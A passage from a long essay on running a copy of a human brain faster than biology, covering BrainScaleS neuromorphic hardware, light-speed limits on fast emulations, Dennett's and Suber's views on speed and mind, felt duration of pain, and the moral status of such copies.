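The BrainScaleS systems, from Heidelberg University and its partners, already run neural circuits thousands of times faster than living cells. Each neuron is an analogue circuit, as in Mahowald and Douglas's chip, and its voltage follows nearly the same equation as the one above. The circuit's time constant is its capacitance divided by the conductance of its leak, and the designers made that ratio small enough to reach this speed.

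The first version, BrainScaleS-1, fills a silicon wafer 20 cm across. Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, put its capacity at nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses, running 10,000 times faster than biology. They say its main weakness is that each neuron circuit can take only 224 inputs. A user can join up to 64 circuits to make one neuron with 14,336 inputs, but a wafer would hold only 3,072 neurons of that size. The wiring between neurons is also limited, so the software that fits a model onto the wafer sometimes has to leave out a synapse because it finds no free circuit for it. Each synapse circuit has a 4-bit weight, or 16 possible settings.

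*Constructive community race* (2025) describes how these limits affected an attempt to run a standard model of a small patch of cortex on one wafer. The model ran 10,000 times faster than real time, but only after the researchers shrank it, partly because cortical neurons need so many inputs.

BrainScaleS-2, the newer version, runs at about the speed in our example, s = 1,000. One chip holds 512 neurons, so larger networks need several chips, and the links between chips are a real example of a delay that doesn't scale. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another. At s = 1,000, that is about a millisecond of brain time, which is tolerable because it is roughly a tenth of a typical neuron's time constant and of the same order as delays in real axons. At s = 10,000, the same links would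 add 9 to 13 ms. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that users can turn the speed-up down if the delay causes trouble for a particular model.

Heinemann and Schemmel (2026), in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, explain that analogue neurons run continuously, so engineers can't pause them or use one circuit to simulate several neurons in turn. A spike in this system carries information only through its arrival time. A late spike therefore conveys the wrong information, and the network may as well drop spikes delayed by congestion. Their proposed design cuts the delay to 16 billionths of a second for each step between chips, or 16 microseconds of brain time. So far they have tested it only in simulation, with a simple router that sends every spike everywhere. A more selective router would add some delay.

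Much faster devices exist, but they are single parts or tiny networks. *Ultralow power artificial synapses using nanotextured magnetic Josephson junctions* (Schneider, Donnelly and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial synapse made of superconductors, which carry current without resistance. The researchers' employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the synapse can fire a billion times a second, compared with 50 times for a brain cell. That firing rate is 20 million times higher, but the comparison is between single components, and the researchers only simulated a larger system. The device also has to stay within a few degrees of absolute zero. IEEE Spectrum's *Superconducting Synapse Could Let Neuromorphic Chips Beat Brain's Energy Efficiency* reports that the synapse's output spikes were too weak to make another such synapse learn, so learning had to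 happen offline. Pell's *Superconducting optoelectronics to scale up brain-inspired computing* says a later NIST circuit, which works with single photons, may "someday" allow systems 100,000 times faster than the brain.

Superconducting neurons exist as well. Harrabi, Cadorim and Milošević (2026), in *Neuromorphic signal processing with superconducting wirelet neurons*, measured thin strips of superconductor that spike between 4 and 40 million times a second, at least 100,000 times as often as our example neuron. Three of these strips sorted images of handwritten digits with 92.9 per cent accuracy. However, all three received the same input, and none sent spikes to another. In place of synapses, software combined their outputs using learned weights.

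### How far can a signal get?

Fast parts are not much use if the signals between them take too long, and no signal travels faster than light. If a connection in the brain has a delay *d*, its counterpart has to deliver the signal within *d/s*. In that time light covers a distance of

$$L = \frac{c\,d}{s}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. With a 10 ms delay and s = 1,000, this comes to 3 km, so the copy could fill a large data centre. At s = 1,000,000, the signal has only 10 nanoseconds, and light travels 3 metres. A connection with a 1 ms delay could span just 30 cm. Signals in cables are slower than light in a vacuum, and electronics at each end takes time too, so the real limits are tighter.

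Anyone building a human brain from present BrainScaleS-1 wafers would meet this limit early. Each wafer has 44 million synapses, so a brain with 100 trillion would need more than two million wafers. Laid edge to edge, they would cover a square about 300 metres across. Light takes a microsecond to travel that far, which at s = 10,000 corresponds to 10 ms in the copy. Stacking the wafers would bring them closer together, but the stack would need cooling.

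The speed of light does not yet limit existing machines. A spike may take 1.3 microseconds to cross the few circuit boards between two BrainScaleS-2 chips in the same metal case, and light would travel 390 metres in that time. Most of the delay comes from routing electronics, which engineers can improve. Nothing here rules out s = 1,000. A factor of a million looks much harder for anything the size of a brain emulation, however fast its individual parts are.

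### The world does not speed up

The proof about the fast neuron holds only if the neuron's input speeds up as well. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, met this condition by also speeding up a simulated bee's body and surroundings. They put a simplified version of a bee's navigation circuit on a small BrainScaleS-2 chip, and an ordinary processor on the same chip ran the simulation. The circuit tracks the direction and distance home as the bee wanders, then steers it back. Each trip took 200 milliseconds and represented 3.3 minutes of flight. The researchers chose that length partly to keep the timing of the neural activity and the flight in realistic proportion. They ran 4,800 trips in about half an hour, which would have taken over 11 days at natural speed.

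Within that virtual world, the bee behaves the same way whatever its speed, making the same turns at the same points in the journey. A human copy in a sufficiently rich virtual world could presumably live the same way, with nothing around it to suggest that it was fast.

Live input from the real world cannot be sped up to match a copy running 1,000 times faster. One second after noon, the copy's cameras would have to show it what will happen 1,000 seconds after noon. Everything outside the copy therefore appears slowed down. A sentence that takes three seconds to say lasts 50 minutes for the copy. Its hearing could not pick out the words, because a voice vibrating 200 times a second would reach it as one vibration every five seconds of its own time. Engineers could record the sentence and play it at 1,000 times the speed, which would make it sound normal. But the copy would still wait 50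 minutes for the recording to finish, and about eight more if the speaker then paused for half a second.

A robot body would be just as awkward. To make the same movement in a thousandth of the time, an arm needs a million times the acceleration, since acceleration scales with distance divided by time squared. No arm could withstand that, so the body has to move at something like human speed. A brain constantly uses feedback from the limbs to correct its movements, and for the copy this feedback would arrive hundreds of times too late. This is the same problem as the unscaled 10 ms delay, except that nobody can shorten this delay because it depends on the outside world.

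The copy's behaviour therefore depends on how much it interacts with slower things. If it is given a page of sums, it produces the same answers as the original would, in a thousandth of the time. In a conversation it soon diverges from the original, because it has time to think about several other things during a pause that the original would have spent waiting for an answer. Its organisation is still the same, but it has had different input and so ends up in different states.

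### Dennett on being fast enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought speed matters mainly because of this relation between a mind and its surroundings. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he replied to Searle that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that works things out too late cannot look after itself. He meant speed relative to the environment. If everything important in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, though it would then be hopeless in our world.

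He imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so he says we might call the fast one "literally a mind" but not the slow one. He adds that no mysterious effect appears above some critical speed. The slow machine would do just as well if someone could slow down the world around it.

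By this standard, the copy at s = 1,000 has an advantage over the beer cans, because a system that is too fast can wait, store its input and release its movements gradually, while one that is too slow cannot catch up. With suitable equipment between it and its body, the fast copy could do everything its original could do in real time. Without that equipment, it would control the body badly, for the reasons above. Dennett's test gives no reason to deny the copy a mind, but the test is about control of behaviour, and Dennett was sceptical that Searle had any further question to raise about "real" minds.

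Dennett also doubted whether an electronic copy would be fast at all. Suppose a neuron's firing depends on information processed by its own molecules, with its enzymes acting as tiny switches. A computer would have to model all that activity before it could work out the neuron's next spike. Its components are fast, but they are much bigger than the molecules, and there are a great many molecules. Even if the neuron's output were "ponderously slow", in Dennett's phrase, the computer might fail to keep up. In that case the copy's speed-up factor would be less than 1, and perhaps only living tissue could control a body as well as a brain does.

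Dennett called this possibility unlikely but not disproved. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás gave him a reason to reject it. A spike is enormous compared with a change in one molecule, so a molecule's result would have to spread and grow before it could affect when the cell fires. It would spread by diffusion, which is so slow that it would cancel all the time gained by computing at such a small scale. Other neuroscientists were less sure but had no better mechanism to propose, and Dennett concluded that the argument was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

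It holds up better as a warning about how much computing power a copy would need. Dennett quotes an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, far beyond the computers of the 1980s. The Fudan model ran far slower than life, even though the largest supercomputers now manage about a thousand times Sejnowski's figure and so, on his estimate, ought to run a brain at s = 1,000. Counting operations leaves out the time it takes to move data, and if the enzymes matter after all, the count is also far too low.

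### Is there a speed at which the light goes out?

Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, accepts most of this but thinks Dennett answered only half of the question. Suber borrows the telecommunications term "baud rate" for the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. A creature's external baud rate, which Dennett discusses, is the speed it needs to survive in its surroundings. But its neurons must first interact in some way to produce the intelligence that copes with those surroundings. Suber calls the speed needed for this the internal baud rate, and asks whether there is any such minimum.

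He imagines a knob that slows down all the electricity and chemistry in a brain. As someone turns it, the mind might cut out at a definite point, fade gradually, or only get slower. Speed changes more in some systems than in others. A slow computer can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work, but if you cool the air in a balloon, its molecules slow down and the balloon shrinks.

The balloon is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its shrinking also depends on relative speed. It shrinks when the air inside it cools because the air outside is still warm and presses on it as hard as before. If the air inside and outside cooled together, the two pressures would fall together and the balloon would stay roughly the same size. The example is therefore closer to Dennett's external rate than to an internal threshold.

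Suber's own argument against a threshold starts from the fact that our neurons take time to exchange signals, yet we don't experience consciousness as a series of jerks. One explanation is that the gaps are too short to notice. Suber suggests another, that a mind made up of these exchanges could not notice the gaps between them however long they were, just as a fingertip cannot feel the empty space inside its own atoms. If that is right, slowing the exchanges would leave a mind "just as sharp, only slower". In principle, people carrying pennies between pails light years apart could then produce an intelligence, given the right pattern of exchanges.

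Many readers will find a mind made of those pails as hard to believe in as the clerk's paperwork, which Chalmers accepts as a mind. Suber thinks that slowness explains much of this reaction, including the appeal of Searle's argument about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese. The man would take ages to produce a sentence, and it is easy to feel that nothing so slow could understand anything. If speed is irrelevant, that feeling is misleading. We should also be careful not to credit a copy at s = 1,000 with a mind simply because it is fast.

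Suber's argument is about slowing down, but it applies equally to speeding up. It would fail in both cases if the gaps mattered even when unnoticed.

### Corresponding states at corresponding times

The answer also affects whether the copy counts as a functional isomorph of the original. In stating Chalmers's principle, Mogensen requires two systems to realise "corresponding states at corresponding times". Suppose that the original and the copy start in the same state at noon. One second later, the copy is in the state that the original would reach at about 12:17, given the same sequence of inputs. If "corresponding times" means the same clock time, the two are not isomorphs, and the principle implies nothing about the copy's experience.

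On another reading, the phrase is about order and proportion. We pair each moment *t* in the brain's history with the moment *t/s* in the copy's, counting both from noon, and compare their states at the paired moments. The states then match at every pair, and the principle implies that the experiences match too.

The clock reading can't be right as it stands. If a perfect copy started an hour late and received the same input an hour late, it would never be in the same state as the original at the same time, but nobody would think the delay had changed its organisation. A defender of the clock reading could allow shifts in time but not changes in speed, arguing that a delayed copy, unlike a fast one, keeps all the original durations. This position is consistent, but it adds a condition on duration that Chalmers's definition does not contain.

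The fast copy might also seem to fail the requirement that the two systems have the same behavioural capacities, since by the clock it can do things the original can't, such as answer a question in a few milliseconds. It meets the requirement only if we measure its behaviour in its own time too. That seems fair for a theory about what goes on inside a system, but it would be no use for Dennett's purposes, because a creature has to time its actions to events in the world.

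Whether a faster copy is a functional isomorph depends on what we count as "organisation". This report uses the order-and-proportion reading because it fits Chalmers's original definition better. But we can't settle by definition whether duration affects experience. Someone who suspects that it does will say that Chalmers defined organisation too loosely.

### Could experience depend on absolute pace?

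Such a suspicion would be right only if some process in the brain had to run at a particular number of events per second to produce experience, however the rest of the system ran. Suber asks whether this critical rate would be a new constant of nature or relative to something physical, such as the distance between the parts. A uniform speed-up could disrupt the copy's experience only if the rate were a constant of nature or depended on something else that stayed fixed as the copy sped up.

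Speed might matter under theories that link consciousness to electromagnetic fields, such as McFadden's, because a field has a physical frequency and the speed of light does not change with s. Suppose the copy's circuits produced a field like the brain's. At s = 1,000, a rhythm of 40 cycles a second in the brain would become 40,000 cycles a second in the copy. A radio wave at that frequency is 7.5 km long, far larger than a brain-sized device, so the field could keep much the same shape from moment to moment. At s = 1,000,000 the wave is only 7.5 metres long, and the shape of the field would begin to change. That change would matter only if experience depends on the field's exact shape. The idea that a field unites an experience does not imply a particular frequency, so a theorist who thinks one is required would have to add that claim and justify it.

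Other proposals do name a pace. One long-standing idea is that neurons produce a unified experience by firing together about 40 times a second. Another is that experience comes in separate frames. Mogensen cites experiments that support frames and regards them as worth taking seriously. He adds that we should not expect to notice any gaps between them, since nobody would be there to register a gap, which is close to what Suber says about neurons. (Integrated information theory also singles out a time scale, but it is the one at which the system's own parts affect one another most, so it would shrink along with them.)

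Even if the experiments on rhythms and frames are sound, they cannot show that absolute pace matters, because all of them were done on brains running at s = 1. A rhythm of 40 cycles a second has a period of 25 ms, slightly longer than our example neuron's time constant of 20 ms. In the copy, the period is 25 microseconds and the time constant is 20 microseconds. Experience might depend on the 25 ms or on the ratio of 25 to 20, and the experiments cannot tell us which, because they did not change one without the other. Body temperature can change the pace a little while roughly preserving the ratio, because warmth speeds up the chemistry of cells, and people are still conscious with a mild fever or a mild chill. But this changes the pace by much less than a factor of two, and does not affect every process equally.

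A fast copy would separate them completely, but asking it about its experience would not show whether pace matters. Suppose the copy lived in a virtual world sped up by the same factor. By the proof at the start of this section, it would say exactly what it would say at s = 1, including that the colours looked bright and that nothing seemed to be missing. It would say this even if its experience vanished at s = 1,000. The view that pace matters to experience but affects nothing else in the system is therefore as hard to test as Type A biological naturalism.

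## Does a faster mind live through more in the same hour?

Felt duration is how long an experience seems to last to the one who has it. If the copy is conscious and its felt duration grows in proportion to its processing speed, a speed-up factor of s = 1,000 would give it about 42 days of experience in one hour by the clock, and it could live through 80 years in a month. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin suggest in *Digital Minds* that a digital mind could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours, which would take a speed-up factor closer to a million.

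### A day's headache in a minute

If the copy lives in a virtual world that is also sped up 1,000 times, a headache that lasts one minute by our clock lasts 1,000 minutes by the copy's. Because the speed-up is uniform, the copy has all the thoughts that the original would have during a 1,000-minute headache. It sees a virtual clock advance by 16 hours and 40 minutes, feels too ill for lunch or dinner, and complains that its head has hurt all day.

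The copy would complain in the same way even if it felt nothing. But if it is conscious, it is hard to deny that its experience keeps up with its processing. Kalish, in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen if it didn't. If all of a mind's processes slowed down but its experience continued at the old pace, the mind would experience a conversation before the other person had spoken. If the processes sped up and experience lagged behind, the mind would finish the conversation before experiencing its start.

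Both outcomes seem absurd, so the copy's minute contains the experiences that normally fill 16 hours and 40 minutes. It is harder to settle whether a minute of pain for the copy should count morally as 16 hours and 40 minutes of pain.

### Which duration counts?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle that where the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say that they are not arguing for this principle.

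In one of their examples, an emulation commits a crime and is sentenced to four years in prison. At s = 1,000, the prisoner would experience 4,000 years if the sentence were measured in calendar time. If it were measured in the prisoner's own time, it would end after about 35 hours.

They also ask whether a fast mind's pain is more urgent than a human's. Suppose a technician can prevent either one minute of pain in a copy that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, or an hour of equally intense pain in a person. By the clock, the person faces 60 times as much pain and should come first. By subjective time, the copy faces 1,000 minutes and the person 60, so the copy should come first. By this measure, the person would come first only if their pain were going to last longer than 16 hours and 40 minutes.

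Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "subjective time" to mean something closer to an amount of processing than to a feeling of how fast time is passing. A stimulant can make thoughts race so that more time seems to have gone by, but they doubt that it speeds up the brain's basic computations much. The drug probably just makes the person switch between more thoughts and spend less time on each.

### What is it for time to feel slow?

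Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that we should not trust the intuition behind the principle until we know what felt duration is. It can't be just a belief about time, because a woman who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. If a pain is worse because it feels longer, the experience itself must differ in some way.

Psychologists have mostly studied how long people think something lasted, which people easily confuse with how fast time felt. Someone who says an evening flew by may only have looked at a clock and been surprised. Some evidence suggests that the two are distinct. For sounds of up to half a minute, how fast people say time felt is unrelated to how long they think the sound lasted.

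The copy might also never feel that time is slow, at least in a virtual world sped up to match it. To address this, Mogensen proposes finding out what changes in a person when time feels slow, and then asking whether that variable normally has a different value in another kind of mind.

The most dramatic human reports come from accidents. Mogensen quotes a student, interviewed by Noyes and Kletti (1977), whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour and who felt that the car took five minutes to stop when it took a few seconds. Most of the people interviewed in that research said their thoughts had sped up. If their whole brains had sped up, they should also have been able to see changes that are normally too quick to see. Stetson and colleagues (2007) tested people's vision during a frightening free fall and found no such improvement. So danger apparently does not put a person in anything like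 the copy's condition.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think that time seems slow in an emergency because our thoughts speed up relative to the events we are watching. Mogensen calls this view cognitivism and finds it plausible. But he says that if a pain seems longer because your thoughts and memories move faster relative to the world, that gives no reason to think it is worse. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense by leaving more room for dread, but then its intensity has changed as well as its felt length.

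Kalish replies that we are imagining the wrong thing. When we picture faster thoughts, we picture a racing mind watching an otherwise normal experience. If somebody sped up your thoughts one by one, it would feel like that at first, but at some point the world would seem to slow down. Kalish suggests that the thoughts sped up by then are the ones that make up *you*.

This seems a good reply in the copy's case. Cognitivism is about thoughts that run alongside perception, whereas in the copy the throbbing of the headache speeds up too. Even if Mogensen is right that racing thoughts do not lengthen a pain in any way that matters, speeding up the whole mind might still do so.

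Mogensen also doubts that amounts of thought have a natural unit. He says that comparing them between very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This is a serious problem for comparing a person with a bee, or with an AI system built very differently, but much less of a problem for comparing the copy with its original. Every neural event in one has a counterpart in the other, so we can count matching events without first deciding how much thought each contains.

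### Counting the frames

A different theory assumes that experience comes in separate frames. Some of the evidence comes from Herzog and colleagues (2020), who showed people a stream of vertical lines containing small sideways shifts. If two opposite shifts came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out and viewers saw neither. With shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were much closer together. This suggests that the brain updates what we see in blocks of about 450 milliseconds and that the third shift fell into a new block.

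The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme holds that how long an event feels depends on how many frames our experience of it takes up. At s = 1,000 the copy would have 1,000 times as many frames in a minute, so on her theory the minute would feel 1,000 times as long.

Mogensen points out that treating more frames of pain as more pain would give absurd results for a mind whose experience was continuous. If an unbroken stretch of consciousness counts as one experience, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second. He therefore looks for a separate reason why the number of frames should matter, and finds two candidates.

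One reason a faster mind might live through more in the same hour is that shorter frames pick up peaks in a pain that longer frames would average out. Suppose that how bad a pain is depends on the square of its intensity, and that the intensity switches rapidly between 2 and 8, spending equal time at each. A mind with long frames feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25. A mind with short frames feels the 2s and the 8s separately, and the average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. But shorter frames make no difference to a steady pain. They would not make the copy's headache worse either, because its pain signals speed up along with its frames, so each frame still averages over the same part of the pattern.

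The other candidate is that we are briefly unconscious between frames, without noticing. If each burst of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, packing the bursts more tightly could fill the gaps with pain. This could make a minute of pain worse by a factor of at most

$$1 + \frac{y}{x}$$

If bursts last 40 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 60, more frequent bursts could multiply the pain by at most 2.5. For a factor of 1,000, the gaps would have to take up 99.9 per cent of our waking lives. Both figures assume that the bursts stay the same length when they become more frequent. In a uniform speed-up, the bursts shrink as much as the gaps, so the copy would be in pain for the same share of each minute as its original. Mogensen adds that clock time is what matters on this account, since the pain is worse because it fills more of the minute.

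Kalish credits Michael St. Jules with spotting a way to avoid the limit. If each frame were instantaneous, it would have no length to add up, and we would have to count frames instead. Kalish thinks instantaneous frames are unlikely.

### Flickering lights and fast animals

If minds can run at different speeds, some animals may already live through more than we do in an hour. One common piece of evidence is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Mogensen puts this rate at about 60 flashes a second for people, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies.

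Jason Schukraft examined this and other evidence in a 2020 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He identified 13 measures, based on animals' nervous systems, their reaction times and how finely their senses divide up time. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that species differ in felt time in ways that matter morally. His best guess was that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He thought the whole range across animals was no more than a factor of 100, with humans about midway, so a copy at s = 1,000 would be far outside it.

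Flicker fusion alone is weak evidence for any of this. It measures how well an animal's vision separates one flash from the next, and an animal could see quickly but think slowly. Schukraft warns against treating vision as a camera with a single frame rate, because human vision has several limits on its speed. Kalish argues that if the frames came faster but the thinking did not, the animal would see each second in finer detail without the second feeling any longer. Conversely, in the free-fall experiment, time seemed to slow down without any gain in what people could see.

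Studying felt time directly would give better evidence, but Schukraft found only a handful of studies that had tried this in humans and none in other animals.

The copy is a much simpler case than an animal because everything in it speeds up together. With fast enough cameras, its flicker-fusion frequency would rise from 60 to 60,000 flashes a second, and its reactions and thoughts would speed up by the same factor. In animals, these measures do not all change together, so we have to decide which of them matter.

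### The lives of Simone

The intuition that subjective time matters is strongest when we compare the same mind at different speeds. In Mogensen's version of this comparison, tiny probes record every neural event in the life of a woman called Simone. After her death, engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, once in under an hour and once over several decades. If the simulations are conscious, each contains the same joys and pains in the same order. Many people conclude that each life is equally good for the person living it, at least as far as its value depends on how it feels. If they are right, that part of a life's value does not depend on how much clock time the life takes.

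Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues that two experiences that feel exactly alike have the same value, because the value of a pain or pleasure depends only on what it is like to have it.

Mogensen replies that to compare two experiences that unfold over time, we have to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. If we match them by the clock, the fast Simone may be an old woman while the slow one is still a baby, so they are not having the same experience. They are having the same experience if we match them by stage of life, but then we are assuming that subjective time is the right guide.

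Suppose instead that two experiences count as alike if there is some way to match their moments so that the subject can't tell the two moments in any pair apart. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a steady pain for one second, and the same mind feeling the same pain for two. If we match each moment *t* of the shorter pain with moment 2*t* of the longer one, the moments in each pair feel the same. The two pains therefore count as alike, even though two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

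The example refutes the argument in that simple form. It is less effective against people who measure pain by the amount of processing, because it doesn't specify that amount. If the mind does twice as much processing in two seconds as in one, they agree that the longer pain is worse. If it does the same amount at half the speed, they deny that the longer pain is worse. But they now need to explain why processing should matter, since they can no longer simply say that the two pains feel the same.

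One possible reason is that if the mind is a computation, its speed is irrelevant. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, goes through a sequence of steps and has no measure of how long each takes. Mogensen answers that this is a well-known gap in the model. Real thinking and experience take time, so a theory that leaves time out is incomplete.

### How much is happening to whom?

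Kalish tries to say why processing should matter. On what Kalish calls the container view, wellbeing is a good thing to have in the universe, and people and animals are the places where it is found. We would then naturally add it up over clock time. If *E(t)* is how well or badly someone feels at time *t*, the total is

$$\int E(t)\,dt$$

On the subject view, wellbeing matters because it matters *to* someone, so we should ask how much of it happens to that subject. Let *T(t)* be how far the relevant part of the subject's mental processing has got by time *t*. The total becomes

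$$\int E(t)\,T'(t)\,dt$$

where *T′(t)* is the speed of that processing. For the original it is 1, and for the copy it is 1,000. If a headache feels like −5 throughout, one clock minute of it adds up to −5 for the original and −5,000 for the copy.

When Kalish put the proposal to Mogensen, Mogensen questioned whether we should identify the subject with a stream of thoughts. We could just as well identify ourselves with our feelings, and then the speed of our thoughts would not obviously affect how much is happening to us.

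Kalish compares experience with other brain processes. In a faster brain, more neurons fire and more hormone molecules act each minute. If a fixed quantity of hormone takes twice as long to pass through a slower brain, we wouldn't say that brain has processed twice as much hormone. Kalish suggests measuring experience the same way, as something that flows faster in a faster mind.

The hormone comparison shows that the subject view is coherent, but we could instead compare pain to the brightness of a lamp. The amount of light a lamp gives out depends on its brightness and on how long it is on by the clock. The clock is the right measure if pain is like brightness, but not if pain is like hormone passing through a brain. Kalish admits that the proposal is incomplete and lists several worries, including that the part of the mind that determines how much consciousness there is might not be the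 part that makes time feel fast or slow.

### Running the copy fast, slow and with a pause

The table shows how much pain the copy has by four measures: clock time, felt time, the number of separate experiences, and the amount of processing. Each figure is a multiple of one minute of the original's pain. The felt-time column assumes that felt duration grows with processing speed.

| Case | Clock time | Felt time | Number of experiences | Processing |
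|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one minute of pain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy at s = 1,000, in pain for one clock minute | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copy at s = 1,000, same neural events as in the original's minute | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy at s = 1/1,000, same neural events | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy at s = 1, same neural events, with an hour's pause halfway | 1 or 61 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Felt time, experiences and processing agree in every row because the copy's speed changes uniformly, but they can disagree in ordinary human life. Time tends to feel longer when we are in pain and shorter when we are enjoying ourselves. Vacchablogga accepts that if felt time is the right measure, our pains count for more and our pleasures for less than they would by the clock. But as Schukraft observes, people do not appear to move in slow motion on a day that feels long, and songs do not sound slower.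 The brain probably does no more processing on such a day than on any other.

The processing measure also depends on what counts as processing. A computer that did every calculation twice to catch errors would perform twice as many operations, but it is hard to believe that the copy running on it would suffer twice as much. It seems better to count simulated neural events than the computer's operations.

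Measuring experience by clock time has strange consequences in the third and fourth rows. If the copy had to go through a painful episode, its operators could make the pain a thousand times less bad by running the episode at s = 1,000, and the copy would notice no difference. Kalish takes an extreme case, comparing one second of agony with half a second of equally intense agony into which a mind fits a million years of its own time. By the clock, the half-second is the better choice. Kalish can't accept that, and few people would choose it for themselves. Mogensen could reply that we shouldn't rely on our intuitions about something we understand so poorly, but this one is hard to give up because the million years would contain every thought and moment of despair that a million years normally would.

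The pause raises a different problem for measuring experience by the clock. Mogensen notes that a paused copy might still feel something, even though nothing is happening in it, because consciousness might work like a modern screen, which holds each image until the next one replaces it. If so, pausing the copy in the middle of a pain would leave it in pain for the whole hour, although it would remember nothing unusual afterwards. Measured by the clock, its minute of pain would then last 61 minutes.

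If a paused copy feels nothing, it should feel nothing during shorter pauses too. A computer fast enough for s = 1,000 could run the copy at s = 1 by simulating a millisecond of brain activity in a microsecond and then waiting for the other 999 microseconds. During a minute of pain, the computer would be working for only 60 milliseconds, so the copy would suffer for only 60 milliseconds of clock time. On a slower computer that needed the whole millisecond for the same work, the copy would suffer for the full minute. Anyone who measures a digital mind's pain by the clock therefore has to say which moments of the machine's activity contain the pain, which can't be read off a clock.

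## Would the copy have the same moral standing as a person?

Whether we measure the copy's pain by the clock or by felt duration matters only if its pain counts morally. That depends on whether the copy has moral status and, if so, whether it has as much as a person.

### Material and origin

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in their material. They call this the principle of substrate non-discrimination. Under their second principle, ontogeny non-discrimination, two beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist.

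The argument for the first principle is that what a being is made of matters no more morally, in itself, than the colour of a person's skin. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, had already defended a version of it, on which substrate is irrelevant if it makes no difference to function or consciousness. The second principle extends what most people believe about human births. A child conceived by in vitro fertilisation has the same moral status as any other, and even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would too. On this principle, coming from a brain scanner and a computer lab would not lower the copy's moral status.

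The first principle applies only if the copy has the same conscious experience as a person, so it does not settle the copy's status by itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say explicitly that it does not imply that a computer could be conscious. Evan Thompson, who links consciousness to living systems that make their own parts, could accept the principle and still deny that an electronic copy has any moral status, while Chalmers could accept it and conclude that the copy is a person's equal. The principle rules out only the view that a copy could have everything a person has, including all the same experiences, and still matter less because its parts are silicon.

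Strictly, the principle does not cover the fast copy, because it differs from a person in speed as well as material. But suppose engineers ran the copy at s = 1 for a year and its experience matched a person's. It would then have the same moral status as a person. If they sped it up and it stayed conscious, it would be odd for that status to change, since its memories, abilities and character would be the same as before.

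### What gives anyone moral status?

The most common view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It is wrong to hurt a mouse because the mouse feels it, even though the mouse cannot reason or talk. On this view, having a person's functional organisation gives the copy moral status only if that organisation is enough for consciousness, as functionalism holds. If consciousness requires living tissue, the copy has no moral status, but only because it has no experiences. Running faster might make the copy suffer more in an hour without raising its status, just as someone who is ill for a month suffers more than someone who is ill for a day but does not matter more as a person.

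Some philosophers think that a being can have interests without feeling anything. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) lists the satisfaction of desires and robust agency among the possible grounds for moral standing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that if preferences are just states that help to explain goal-directed behaviour, a digital mind can have them whether or not it is conscious. The copy would make plans and try to avoid deletion, so on this view its organisation alone would give it moral standing, whatever it was made of.

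By that definition, though, a thermostat might have a preference about the temperature, so most people would want to add a condition. If the condition is that the being must endorse its own desires, the copy still meets it. If getting what it wants must feel good, the answer depends again on whether the copy is conscious. Speed would let the copy form more preferences in a day, but it would also frustrate some of them, because the copy would wait a thousand times as long, by its own time, for anyone to answer a letter.

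Many people think rationality gives humans a higher moral status than other animals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the relevant abilities sapience, and leave open whether a sapient being with no experiences would have any moral status. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such a being could be a person. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full and equal member of society needs two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which is roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience. They do not think any present AI system has both, but a faithful copy of an ordinary adult presumably would.

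They prefer this account mainly because political rights should not depend on a theory of consciousness that reasonable citizens could reject. This seems sensible for deciding who may vote or own property. The account explains less convincingly why it would be wrong to delete a copy that felt nothing. Such a copy would lose nothing it could have enjoyed, so the wrong would have to lie in thwarting its plans. Rationality also cannot be the only ground of moral status, because newborn babies have moral status without being rational.

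Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that people exercise the two moral powers over a whole life, so they doubt that an AI program that lasts only a few minutes could be a person. This doubt may apply less to a fast copy of a brain, because at s = 1,000, ten minutes is nearly a week for the copy, and it starts with decades of its original's memories.

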